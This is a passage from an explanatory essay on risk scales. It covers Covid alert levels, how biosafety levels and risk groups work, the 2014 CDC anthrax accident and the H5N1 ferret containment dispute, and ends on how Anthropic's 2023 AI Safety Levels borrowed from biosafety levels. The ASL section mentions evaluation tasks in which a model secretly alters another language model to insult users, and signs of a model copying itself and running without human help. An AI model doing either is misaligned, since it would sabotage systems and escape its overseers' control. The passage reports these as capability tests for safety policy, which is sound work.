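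The death tolls don't show which scale was better. New Zealand recorded 25 Covid deaths in 2020 and the United Kingdom more than 70,000, but New Zealand is remote, closed its border to nearly all foreigners in March, and locked down when it had only a few hundred cases. It would probably have done about as well if it had published the same rules without numbering them.

### What gives way when the number and the response don't fit

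In all four cases, officials had tied a response to a number, and sooner or later the response didn't fit the number. They then reacted in different ways.

Sometimes the pressure was to change the description of the danger. This may have happened with the American colours in February 2003, and several governments openly asked WHO for such a change in May 2009. In England in June 2020, the description stayed the same and the government departed from the response attached to it. In New Zealand, ministers rewrote the response. Changing the description is the most worrying of these, because it misleads everyone else who relies on it. But the evidence that it actually happened is thin, consisting of one anonymous official in 2003 and a request in 2009 that WHO didn't grant.

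These cases give some support to publishing a description of the danger separately from the decision about what to do, as Britain does for terrorism and WHO has recommended since 2013. They don't show that the separation improves results, because the American replacement for the colour-coded levels had issued no alerts by 2015, and Covid-19 didn't test WHO's new influenza phases because it isn't influenza. New Zealand's levels also suggest that a single number can work well if everyone treats it as an instruction and one body has authority to set it. The American colours had neither advantage, since the federal government chose the colour and thousands of agencies, states and companies each decided what it meant.

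## What biosafety levels require and how a laboratory chooses one

A biosafety level is an instruction, as New Zealand's Covid alert levels were, but each laboratory chooses a level for each piece of work instead of a government setting one for the whole country. The standard guide in the United States is a manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The current edition, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* (2020), states in its foreword that the core principle is to assess the risk of the particular work, because no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions.

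### What each level adds

Laboratory workers catch infections in five main ways, according to a biosafety guide from Stony Brook University. They prick themselves with something sharp, splash material onto their skin or into their eyes, swallow it, get bitten or scratched by an animal, or breathe it in. People usually notice the first four, but they can't see an aerosol, a cloud of droplets fine enough to float. Even pipetting can create one. Investigators suspect that aerosols cause up to 80% of reported laboratory infections.

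Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The table follows *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, with a few details from a university chart of the manual's previous edition.

| Level | Microbes | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill consistently | Hand-washing, no eating or drinking, care with sharp objects, regular disinfection | Gloves, and eye protection as needed | A bench and a sink |
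| BSL-2 | Cause human disease, with moderate risk to staff | Limited access, a health programme for staff | A biosafety cabinet for any step that may splash or make an aerosol | A steam steriliser available |
| BSL-3 | Can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | Controlled access, two containers for any live material that leaves | A cabinet for all work with live microbes, solid-front gowns, respirators as needed | Two self-closing doors in a row, air flowing into the room, a hands-free sink near the exit |
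| BSL-4 | Often fatal, able to infect staff through the air, no vaccine or treatment | A change of clothes on the way in and a shower on the way out, daily checks of containment and life support | Full-body suits with their own air supply | Airlocks, a sealed shell of walls, floor and ceiling, ventilation that doesn't recirculate air |

BSL-1 requires mostly good hygiene and suits teaching laboratories that grow harmless bacteria.

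The precautions added at BSL-2 mainly protect against infection through needle injuries, splashes and swallowing, the three routes that North Dakota State University lists for this level. The most important equipment is the biosafety cabinet, a workbench inside a ventilated box. Air flows in past the worker's arms and leaves through a fine filter, so droplets from a splash stay inside. Staff can still do much of their work on an open bench, because the microbes they handle at BSL-2 don't usually infect people through the air.

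BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Staff open containers of live microbes only inside a safety cabinet, and the room acts as a second barrier if something escapes the cabinet. The ventilation keeps the air pressure in the laboratory lower than in the corridor, so air flows in when somebody opens a door. The entrance has two doors, and one stays shut while the other is open. These building features protect people outside the laboratory more than the person at the bench, who relies on the cabinet and perhaps a respirator.

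BSL-4 guards against the same routes of infection as BSL-3. Nipah virus, which laboratories handle at BSL-4, is dangerous to breathe in, as is the tuberculosis bacterium. But a worker who inhales tuberculosis bacteria because the cabinet and the room both failed can take antibiotics. Without a treatment, a BSL-4 laboratory needs more barriers between the microbe and people. For example, the air pressure in workers' suits is higher than in the room, so a torn suit leaks air outwards. Some BSL-4 laboratories use sealed cabinets with built-in gloves instead of suits.

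BSL-4 is also for close relatives of these microbes when nobody yet knows how they spread. The level then depends as much on what is unknown as on the danger, and it may turn out to be stricter than necessary.

### Six steps to a level

The sixth edition describes risk assessment as a cycle of six steps. In Stony Brook University's version, the laboratory has to:

1. Identify the hazards of the microbe: how easily it infects people, how ill they get, how it reaches them, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists.
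2. Identify the hazards of the procedure, such as aerosols, needles, infected animals, or large or concentrated volumes.
3. Choose a biosafety level, and any extra precautions the first two steps call for.
4. Go over the choice with a biosafety professional and the institution's biosafety committee.
5. Check that staff have the necessary skills and that the safety equipment works.
6. Revisit the assessment regularly, and whenever the work changes.

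The biosafety level is therefore a result of the assessment. A researcher who decides that work is BSL-2 because the laboratory is BSL-2 has done the steps in reverse. Microbes also have risk groups, numbered 1 to 4 by the harm they can do, but these belong to the first step and don't determine the third.

Some institutions state explicitly that the choice of level depends on the procedure. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, teaches staff to set an initial level based on the hazards, then a final one after they have reviewed the procedures and decided whether the risk is acceptable. Florida State University gives a usual level for each microbe and tells researchers to go up one level for certain kinds of work. For some viruses, these include work that may produce aerosols, involves infected animals or uses large quantities.

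The appropriate level can also depend on whether staff are vaccinated. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a set of slides by the NIH biosafety official Potts, lists the Central European viruses that cause tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection, among the changes in the 2020 edition. CDC and NIH now recommend BSL-3 for these viruses, provided that everyone at risk has been vaccinated. So two laboratories doing the same experiment with the same virus in identical rooms could need different levels if the staff of only one are vaccinated.

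According to CDC's *Biological Risk Assessment Process*, the institution decides which risks are acceptable and checks that any precautions it adds are effective. Two institutions could therefore reasonably make different decisions about the same work.

### Anthrax and SARS-CoV-2 at different levels

The bacterium that causes anthrax can infect people through the skin, gut or lungs, and it forms spores, dormant cells that can survive for years. Suppose a hospital laboratory receives blood from a farmer with a suspicious sore, while a vaccine laboratory wants to grow 20 litres of the same bacterium.

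Both laboratories reach the same answer at the first step because they handle the same microbe, but they reach different answers at the second. The University of Pittsburgh tells its staff that the greatest laboratory hazard from anthrax is breathing in airborne cultures or spores, so the risk depends mainly on how many bacteria could get into the air. Suppose a pipetting mistake turns a millionth of a litre of liquid into an aerosol. If the farmer's blood contains 1,000 bacteria per millilitre, the mistake releases about one bacterium. A dense culture can contain a billion per millilitre, in which case the same mistake would release a million.

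CDC and NIH therefore recommend BSL-2 for patients' samples and small cultures grown for diagnosis, and BSL-3 for large quantities, high concentrations and anything likely to make an aerosol. As a result, one of the manual's tables, shown in Potts's slides, lists the anthrax bacillus and a close relative at a range of levels, from 2 to 3.

The biosafety level for work with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, has varied by task and over time. The table compares CDC's rules in *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2021) with those in *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024). The 2021 entry for large volumes comes from WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020).

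| Work | Anthrax bacillus | SARS-CoV-2 in 2021 | SARS-CoV-2 since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from a patient's sample | BSL-2 | BSL-2 | At least BSL-2 |
| Growing a small culture | BSL-2 for diagnosis | BSL-3 | At least BSL-2 |
| Concentrating the microbe | BSL-3 | BSL-2 room with BSL-3 precautions, for sewage tests | At least BSL-2, for sewage tests |
| Large volumes | BSL-3 | BSL-3 | At least BSL-2, with further assessment from 10 litres |

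In 2021, growing SARS-CoV-2 required a higher biosafety level than testing a patient for it, because a culture usually contains far more virus than a swab. By December 2024, the minimum for both was BSL-2. Vaccines and treatments were widely available by then, and most people had some immunity, so an infection in the laboratory or a leak from it would probably do less harm.

The new level is a minimum. CDC tells research laboratories to consider extra precautions if they generate aerosols, modify the virus genetically or work with large volumes. One laboratory may therefore still reasonably grow the virus at BSL-3 while another uses BSL-2.

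When CDC and NIH revised the manual in 2020, they lowered the level for West Nile virus to BSL-2. They raised the level to BSL-3 for most work with samples containing the bacterium that causes melioidosis, a serious tropical infection, but kept BSL-2 for starting a culture from a patient's sample.

The entry "BSL-2 room with BSL-3 precautions" resembles New Zealand's "level 2.5". Laboratories that concentrated virus from sewage in 2021 needed one-way airflow, a biosafety cabinet, respirators, and separate places to put on and take off protective clothing, but not a complete BSL-3 building. The combination made sense, but no single number describes it, and someone told only "BSL-2" would have left out the respirators.

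Hospital laboratories often can't complete the first step, because their job is to find out which microbe is in the sample. The sixth edition therefore includes what Potts calls "trigger points" for them. One is the growth of anything from a part of the body that should be sterile, such as the blood. Another is growth only on chocolate agar, a nutrient jelly coloured by heated blood. When staff see one of these signs, they treat the sample as possibly containing a dangerous microbe before they identify it. Until then, they take the precautions they use for every patient's sample.

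### Why a level is not a guarantee

A biosafety level specifies which precautions to take. Unlike a safety integrity level, it does not include a failure rate, such as an expected number of infections or escapes. Staff at BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories test the building every year, but an airflow test can show only that the ventilation works, not that people will use the laboratory properly.

In June 2014 CDC had an accident of this kind at its laboratories in Atlanta. Scientists in a BSL-3 laboratory were working on a faster way to identify dangerous bacteria with a machine that analyses their proteins. They treated anthrax bacteria with formic acid to kill them, spread some of the material on nutrient plates and waited 24 hours. Nothing grew, so they passed samples to BSL-2 laboratories, where people handled them as dead material and didn't always use a biosafety cabinet. A week later somebody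 found anthrax growing on the original plates, which were still in the incubator.

CDC identified dozens of staff who might have come into contact with live bacteria and offered them antibiotics. Nobody fell ill, and in its report on the accident CDC judged it very unlikely that the bacteria had reached anyone. It also found that the scientists had used a method nobody had shown to kill anthrax spores, and that no senior colleague had approved a written plan. The scientists had chosen a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked.

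The doors and ventilation of the BSL-3 laboratory could not have prevented this, because somebody carried the bacteria out. BSL-2 was a reasonable level for the laboratories that received them, since it is the recommended level for small live samples of anthrax, but people who believe a sample is dead don't take BSL-2 precautions with it.

The check for growth was reasonable in principle, but a clean plate is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a tube contains 100 million spores and a treatment kills all but one in a million. That sounds thorough, yet 100 spores survive. If staff spread 1% of the material on a plate, each survivor has a 99% chance of being left in the tube. The chance that all 100 are left there is:

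0.99 × 0.99 × ... (100 times) = about 37%

So even a perfect plate would show no growth more than a third of the time. In the real case the wait was also too short, because a few damaged spores may need longer than a day to form visible colonies.

The 2020 edition has more detail on moving samples from BSL-3 to a lower level. It also has a new appendix on how to kill microbes and verify that they are dead, which Potts says applies to lower-risk microbes as well as the most dangerous ones. These additions address the gap that the 2014 accident exposed, though they work only if laboratory staff follow them.

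A laboratory could also choose the wrong level because it has misidentified the microbe. According to ABSA International, the sixth edition warns that automated systems may misidentify anthrax, and it links some laboratory infections with *Brucella*, a bacterium that people usually catch from livestock, to staff who had misclassified it.

This fits the finding, cited in WHO's manual, that human factors caused most recent laboratory infections. Some of the precautions at each level, such as the airflow at BSL-3, work without anyone thinking about them, but others depend on staff remembering them even when they are tired. A laboratory with expensive ventilation but careless staff could well be riskier than a simpler one with careful staff and a lower biosafety level.

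### Is the US manual binding?

In the BMBL's foreword, CDC and NIH describe it as an advisory document that is not meant to be a regulation, though they accept that some people may use it as one. According to Potts, no one polices compliance with it.

The editors removed "should" and "must" from the recommendations for laboratories in the 2020 edition. The previous edition said that the supervisor "must enforce" the rules on who may enter, and the new one says that the supervisor "enforces" them. The new wording is still an instruction, although it reads like a description.

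Other rules can make the advice compulsory. The fifth edition of CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2009) acknowledged in its foreword that laws and regulations had already done so in some circumstances. Separate federal regulations cover laboratories that hold anthrax and other especially dangerous microbes. A laboratory also needs NIH's permission to use a lower level for certain genetically engineered poxviruses.

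The latest federal policy on dangerous biology, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released in July, doesn't change what any biosafety level requires. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a microbe more harmful, for example by helping it spread, and that could have serious consequences for society. It mentions BSL-3 and BSL-4 only to count building or renovating such laboratories as life sciences research, which brings federal funding for that work under the policy too.

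In an ordinary assessment, a more dangerous experiment leads to a stricter level or extra precautions, and the work can usually go ahead. Under the 2026 policy, however, moving a banned experiment to BSL-4 doesn't make it eligible for federal money. For borderline projects, researchers must write a plan showing how they will avoid creating the more dangerous microbe, rather than how they would contain it.

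## Risk groups and biosafety levels: two scales with the same four numbers

Risk groups classify microbes from 1 to 4 by the harm they can do to people and communities. Biosafety levels use the same four numbers for levels of protection. A higher number means a greater hazard on the first scale and stricter protection on the second, but people often treat the two as one scale.

The table compares them. The group definitions come from NIH and from WHO's 2004 manual. *Risk Group Classification*, a chart from the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), includes both.

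| Number | Risk group: disease and treatment (NIH) | Risk group: danger to one person and to the community (WHO, 2004) | Biosafety level: typical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not associated with disease in healthy adults | None or low for both | Good hygiene, a bench and a sink |
| 2 | Rarely serious, and doctors can often prevent or treat it | Moderate for one person, low for the community | A safety cabinet for work that may splash or make an aerosol |
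| 3 | Serious or lethal, and doctors may be able to prevent or treat it | High for one person, low for the community | A cabinet for all work with live microbes, air flowing into the room |
| 4 | Likely to be serious or lethal, and doctors usually can't prevent or treat it | High for both | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, airlocks |

The University of Auckland (2024) tells its staff that risk groups classify microbes by their potential to cause disease, while biosafety levels prescribe the containment needed to work with them safely. A committee may move a microbe from risk group 3 to risk group 2 if doctors find that it kills fewer people than they thought, but buying a better safety cabinet doesn't change its risk group.

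### One number for severity, spread and treatment

A microbe's risk group depends on how ill it makes people, how easily it spreads and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, which alone would suggest group 4. But the virus hardly ever passes between people, and vaccination soon after a bite prevents the disease. NIH puts it in group 2 and the European Union puts it in group 3.

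Tuberculosis also fits its risk group poorly. Under WHO's 2004 definition, group 3 microbes don't ordinarily spread from person to person, but tuberculosis spreads through coughing. The bacterium is in group 3 anyway, largely because antibiotics can usually cure the disease.

Risk groups take treatments and vaccines into account, so a new medicine can lower a microbe's group even if the microbe hasn't changed. British regulators, who call them "hazard groups", put SARS-CoV-2 in group 3 early in the pandemic and later moved it to group 2. Since a vaccine is a safeguard, a risk group isn't a pure measure of hazard, but it is still a hazard rating because a laboratory can't change it by improving its own precautions.

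The right risk group for a microbe can also depend on the country. WHO's 2004 manual advised each country to draw up its own list, taking account of local immunity, population density, hygiene standards and the presence of animals or insects that carry the microbe. For example, a virus that needs a tropical mosquito is a much smaller threat to Iceland than to Brazil. Some countries put the anthrax bacterium in group 2 and others in group 3, according to Bickell's blog post *Behind the Biohazard Sign*, which draws on ABSA International's database of risk groups. So the description "a group 3 microbe" is incomplete without the name of the country or authority that made the list.

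A microbe missing from NIH's list isn't automatically in risk group 1. Florida State University repeats NIH's rule that someone must assess an unlisted microbe based on its known and potential properties and its relationship to listed microbes.

### How both scales came to have four steps

The scales resemble each other because they share a history. From 1969, American laboratories used a booklet by what is now the CDC, called *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*. The 1974 edition sorted etiologic agents, which are microbes that cause disease, into classes 1 to 4 by hazard. It also had a class 5 for animal diseases that American law kept out of the country, but this was a legal category and did not rank above class 4.

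The best-known numbered set of precautions came from genetics. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and nobody knew whether microbes carrying this recombinant DNA would be dangerous. Scientists who met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 recommended four levels of containment, called minimal, low, moderate and high. NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment numbered P1 to P4.

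The biosafety scale could have had more or fewer than four levels. One CDC safety guide of the time listed 31 combinations of practices, equipment and building features, while the National Cancer Institute used three levels for viruses that can cause cancer. Even five precautions, each of which a laboratory can adopt or leave out, allow 31 combinations, not counting the one with no precautions.

NIH gave two reasons for having only four levels. Scientists could not yet judge the dangers of recombinant DNA accurately enough to justify finer steps. They could also get more degrees of protection by combining the physical levels with biological containment, which meant putting the new DNA into a microbe so weakened that it would be very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

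The 1976 guidelines also allowed some substitution within a level. Staff could do P3 work in a room without P3's special airflow if they worked inside a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. But NIH described P1 to P4 as roughly equivalent to CDC's four classes of microbe, so the scales for rooms and microbes were already linked.

The same people then carried the numbers over to ordinary microbiology. NIH's *Laboratory Safety Monograph* (1979) supplemented the recombinant DNA guidelines, but NIH's director expected it to be useful to anyone who worked with potentially hazardous organisms. Emmett Barkley of the National Cancer Institute chaired the committee that prepared it, and John Richardson of CDC was a member. They later edited the first edition of the US biosafety manual, which CDC and NIH published in 1984.

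The National Research Council's *Biosafety in the Laboratory* (1989) reprints an early version of that manual. In it, CDC and NIH wrote that biosafety levels 1 to 4 "parallel" P1 to P4 and are "consistent with" the criteria for CDC's classes 1 to 4. They took their basic format from the 1969 booklet and the idea of "categorizing infectious agents and laboratory activities into four classes or levels". That phrase covers both agents and activities, which later readers would confuse.

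There may have been a practical reason to organise precautions around microbes. By 1976, surveys of laboratory infections had recorded 3,921 cases, and fewer than one in five involved a known accident. In most of the rest, investigators knew only that the person had "worked with the agent", so they could identify the microbe but not the step in the work that had released it.

### "BSL-4 virus"

CDC and NIH wrote in the early manual that the right level depends on both the microbe and the work. But they also described microbes as "assigned to" a level, and gave Lassa fever virus as a typical example for level 4. Journalists still call Ebola a "BSL-4 virus", and some people now call AI models "ASL-3 models".

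The phrase "BSL-4 virus" usually means a virus that experts advise handling at BSL-4, and it does little harm among people who know that. Taken literally, it assigns a containment level to the virus itself. The trade magazine Lab Manager calls the sentence "We work with a Level 3 organism" a category error, and usually a sign that somebody has skipped the risk assessment.

The standard tables encourage the mistake by making it easy to look up a microbe and read off the precautions without asking what the laboratory will do with it. The US manual's summary of the levels lists microbes right after the level number, before any of the precautions, and Lab Manager also puts microbes first. Ohio University's *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels* even ends its description of the level 1 microbes with "RG1", for risk group 1. The tables include microbes because people choosing a level need to know what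 it is for.

The definitions of the biosafety levels also depend mostly on the microbe. In the fifth edition of their biosafety manual, CDC and NIH listed the main criteria for the four levels as infectivity, severity of disease, transmissibility and the nature of the work.

Ohio University tells its researchers that the biosafety level will "in general" be the same as the highest risk group among their microbes. That is usually true, but it is a bad rule. HIV is in risk group 3, yet hospital laboratories test blood from people with HIV at BSL-2, because the virus doesn't infect people through the air. If each of those hospitals had to build a BSL-3 laboratory, few could offer the tests.

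The rule can also make a laboratory too relaxed about a group 2 microbe when the procedure calls for more than BSL-2.

Like the anthrax bacterium, *Brucella* has more than one biosafety level. A list from the Weizmann Institute of Science (2019) puts it in NIH's risk group 3, while Florida State University's *Biological Agents and Associated Biosafety Levels* marks it under both BSL-2 and BSL-3. Stony Brook University tells staff they can safely handle some group 3 microbes at BSL-2 under certain conditions.

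CDC and NIH corrected the assumption in the risk assessment chapter of their manual's fifth edition, where they wrote of the risk groups, "They correlate with but do not equate to biosafety levels." They made the same point in different words in the sixth edition. In the manual's *Agent Summary Statements*, they recommend containment for particular microbes, but call these recommendations only a starting point and no substitute for a laboratory's own assessment.

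A microbe's risk group and the biosafety level used to work with it don't always have to match, but they do at level 4 because, according to Lab Manager, NIH requires BSL-4 for all work with group 4 microbes.

### WHO gives up the numbers

WHO had used both scales in its manual since the earlier editions, and it tried to correct the confusion between them before attempting a reform. In the third edition, in 2004, it included a table that related risk groups to biosafety levels but said the table did not "equate" them. It told laboratories to choose a level by professional judgement after a risk assessment, rather than automatically from the microbe's group. But the table still listed group 1 beside level 1, and so on up to 4, so readers could easily remember the matching numbers and forget the warning.

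In the fourth edition, published in 2020, WHO stopped using either scale to organise its advice. In the foreword, WHO accepts that the groups and levels may be a logical starting point, but says they led to "the misconception" that a microbe's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. WHO explains that the actual risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence.

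Laboratories that follow WHO's new manual assess the risk of the planned work, and the manual describes three sets of measures for lowering it. Every laboratory must meet the core requirements, such as good working practices, training and safe waste disposal, even if the risks are minimal. If these aren't enough, the laboratory adds heightened control measures. Maximum containment measures are for very high risks, especially work where an escape could be catastrophic.

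A laboratory can adopt the heightened measures individually, unlike the requirements of a biosafety level. One that needs a safety cabinet and respirators can add those without rebuilding its ventilation. Under the old system, it had to meet all of BSL-3 or invent a hybrid, as CDC did for sewage tests.

### What the reform gains and loses

The main gain is that laboratories can make better use of limited resources. WHO (2021) argued this when it announced the new manual, contrasting flexibility with the "conventional equation" of risk group and biosafety level, and gave Covid-19 as an example. People did rapid tests outside laboratories, technicians ran PCR tests (which detect a virus's genetic material) in ordinary laboratories, and researchers grew the virus under heightened measures. The virus's risk group was the same in all three cases, so nobody could have used it to choose the right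 setting for each.

The difference matters most in poor countries. Suppose a health ministry can fund either one full BSL-3 laboratory in the capital or ten simpler laboratories with good cabinets and well-trained staff. If most of the work is testing patients' samples, the ten may be safe enough and far more useful. Requiring BSL-3 for every risk group 3 microbe would rule them out.

An architect or inspector can learn a great deal from the label "BSL-3", but very little from "heightened control measures" without a list of those measures. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2022) explains that the heightened measures cover topics that used to come under both BSL-2 and BSL-3, and that the maximum measures cover BSL-4. "Heightened control measures" therefore now applies both to a hospital laboratory with a single cabinet and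 to a building with controlled airflow and guarded doors.

The reform also relies on laboratories to assess risks well. WHO itself lists inadequate or ignored risk assessments among the causes of recent laboratory exposures. A menu is clearly better than a fixed list for an experienced team with a biosafety officer, but a small laboratory with high staff turnover may be safer with a list that somebody else wrote, even if some of the items are unnecessary.

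It would be hard to find out which effect is larger. The United States, for example, has long lacked a national system for reporting laboratory infections, so there is no good count from before the change to compare with a later one.

### Most countries kept the levels

WHO's manual is advisory, and countries can keep using risk groups. According to ABSA International, the 2020 edition still lists classification by risk group as one possible basis for national rules.

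The United States still uses biosafety levels, and CDC still publishes the sixth edition of its manual, which is organised around them. The University of Auckland still uses both scales. Even biosafety specialists still use the old terms. In its 2022 summary of WHO's reform, ABSA International says the maximum containment measures are for "biosafety level 4 agents".

European Union law keeps the levels and ties them to the risk groups. Under a directive that protects workers from biological agents, work with a group 2, 3 or 4 microbe requires at least the containment level with the same number. WHO calls this matching of groups to levels a misconception, but in the EU it is the legal minimum, and employers may choose a stricter level.

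The rule caused trouble in 2020, when the EU put SARS-CoV-2 in group 3. Millions of routine Covid tests would have had to go to level 3 laboratories. To avoid this, the EU added a note to the virus's entry in the list, allowing level 2 laboratories to do diagnostic work that doesn't involve growing the virus. WHO wants risk assessment to match containment to the work in this way for every virus.

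### Flu in ferrets: level 3 or level 4?

The H5N1 bird flu virus is very deadly but has rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam introduced mutations into H5N1 and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it spread on its own. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison put a mutated H5N1 gene into the virus that caused the 2009 flu pandemic.

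Both teams worked at BSL-3 with extra precautions, often called "enhanced" BSL-3. In the United States, these precautions for the most dangerous flu viruses included respirators, filters on the air leaving the laboratory and a shower on the way out. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments, partly so that governments could decide how to contain them. The Public Health Agency of Canada then asked for containment level 4 for any work in Canada with H5N1 viruses engineered to spread easily between mammals, while the American and Dutch authorities accepted enhanced level 3.

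The risk group didn't resolve the disagreement. NIH classified H5N1 as risk group 3. By WHO's 2004 definitions, a group 4 microbe usually causes serious disease, spreads readily and has no effective treatment. Nobody could be sure whether the modified viruses met the first two conditions. None of the ferrets that caught them through the air died, and nobody could ethically test whether the viruses would spread between people. The drug oseltamivir worked against them in the laboratory, but no country had enough doses of a matching vaccine for a pandemic.

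The two sides were partly arguing about how dangerous the viruses were, but even if they had agreed on that, they would still have had to decide what precautions to take. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Michael Hanna argued for BSL-4 in the journal *mBio*, where the flu researcher Adolfo García-Sastre defended enhanced BSL-3.

The argument for level 4 is strongest if its extra barriers prevent many escapes. Suppose a virus escapes from an enhanced level 3 laboratory once in 1,000 years of work, and from a level 4 laboratory once in 5,000. Over ten years, ten laboratories would then have about a 10% chance of an escape at level 3 and 2% at level 4. If an escape could start a pandemic that killed millions, that reduction in risk would be worth almost any reasonable cost.

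But those rates are invented. Somebody who thinks enhanced level 3 already prevents nearly all the escapes that level 4 would prevent has much less reason to insist on suits and airlocks. Requiring level 4 also means less research gets done, since few such laboratories exist and most flu specialists don't work in them. Canada had only one, in Winnipeg. Researchers who expected the experiments to help with vaccines or with spotting dangerous strains in birds gave that loss a lot of weight, while critics who doubted the benefits gave it very little.

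In WHO's later vocabulary, Rotterdam and Wisconsin would have had heightened control measures and Canada would have required maximum containment, but the two sides would still have disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Laboratories would at least have had to list their measures, because "heightened" does not specify them.

In February 2013 NIH added its own list of enhancements to the rules for research on H5N1 viruses that spread between mammals. It kept the viruses in risk group 3 and set containment at BSL-3 with those enhancements.

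## What AI Safety Levels took from biosafety levels

NIH could add precautions for H5N1 and leave the virus in risk group 3 because it had one number for the microbe and another for the laboratory. When Anthropic drew up levels for AI models in 2023, it used a single number for both a model's hazard and the precautions required.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy dealt only with catastrophes, by which the company meant thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic wrote that its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels. The passage links to Wikipedia's article on biosafety levels, not to the CDC and NIH manual.

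Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, devised the levels himself, according to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, which he gave that November. He told the summit that each level had an "if-then structure": if a model shows certain dangerous abilities, the company won't release it or train a more powerful one until certain safeguards are in place.

### The levels as first defined

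Anthropic defined three levels and left the rest for later. The table shortens its own summary.

| Level | Dangerous abilities | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs only, such as advice on biological weapons that is too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves, tests for signs of ASL-3 | A published description of the model, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests |
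| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level ability to act on its own | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to beat, and states only at significant expense | Attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, automatic detection of misuse, controls on staff use |

Anthropic had to take containment measures just to train and store a model, and deployment measures before anyone, including its own staff, used it. The containment measures consisted mostly of protecting the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.

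Anthropic put Claude 2, then its newest model, at ASL-2. An ASL-2 model might repeat dangerous information that a search engine could also find, or offer information that was hard to find elsewhere but too unreliable to help an attacker much.

A model qualified as ASL-3 if it made a deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic planned to test for these signs with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as secretly altering another language model so that it insulted anyone who asked its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

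### Footnote 4: the level of a model "colloquially"

In footnote 4, Anthropic explained that "ASL-N", like "BSL-N", referred primarily to a set of safety measures. It added that calling a model ASL-3 was "colloquially useful" if its abilities required ASL-3 measures but not yet ASL-4 measures. Anthropic therefore knowingly allowed the same label to serve as both a protection level and a hazard rating.

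The colloquial meaning was already the main one elsewhere. In the body of the policy, Anthropic defined "an ASL-3 model" by what the model can do. In the announcement, it wrote that ASL-2 "refers to systems" with early signs of dangerous abilities, and described the other levels the same way. Someone who read only the announcement would have taken the levels for a hazard rating.

Some readers took the footnote's primary meaning instead. GovAI describes the ASLs of the first policy as the name for the required safeguards.

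Amodei has also described biosafety levels as if they were a hazard rating. At an early 2025 event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said that the biosafety system is about "how dangerous various pathogens are" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). That describes risk groups, not biosafety levels. He was speaking off the cuff, and plenty of people confuse the two scales, but he may well have had the same picture in mind when he designed the ASLs. He also still spoke of "an ASL-3 model", months after Anthropic had officially stopped using the levels for models.

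### Footnote 5: the level can fall while the model stays the same

In footnote 5, Anthropic wrote that it might later move a model from ASL-3 down to ASL-2 if defences against the danger improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. In both cases the model would add less to the risk than it used to.

The reasons look alike only if one counts what the model adds. Suppose that one group of terrorists would carry out a successful biological attack in the next decade without a certain model, and that 20 would succeed with its help:

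| Situation | Attacks without the model | Attacks with the model | Attacks the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company trains the model | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| New defences stop 95% of attacks | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Similar instructions spread online | 19 | 20 | 1 |

In each of the last two situations, the model adds about one attack, so Anthropic could have lowered the model's level in either. But the new defences make everyone safer, while the spread of instructions leaves the world with 19 attacks even if nobody uses the model.

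Biosafety ratings can fall when defences improve, as when British regulators moved SARS-CoV-2 to a lower hazard group. In *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, the AI safety commentator Vaniver accepted lowering a model's level for the same reason, but not because information had spread. Otherwise, a company whose model leaked a dangerous recipe would have a reason to want the recipe published elsewhere. Vaniver suggested comparing models with a fixed baseline, such as what search engines could find in 2021, but such a baseline would go out of date. With one from 2019, a model might have to avoid talking about the coronavirus.

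Vaniver also pointed out that the same information can be riskier from one source than another. A search engine might report suspicious searches to the police, so an AI model that gives the same information without reporting the user could make an attacker less likely to be caught.

In the comparison, Anthropic did not count what other companies' language models could do, because each company could then excuse a dangerous model by pointing to somebody else's. The footnote allows the baseline to move, which doesn't quite fit the main text, where Anthropic measured the added risk against "today's baseline".

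### The first version was a combined scale

The three tests for telling a hazard rating from a protection level give different results depending on whether "ASL" describes the model or the safeguards.

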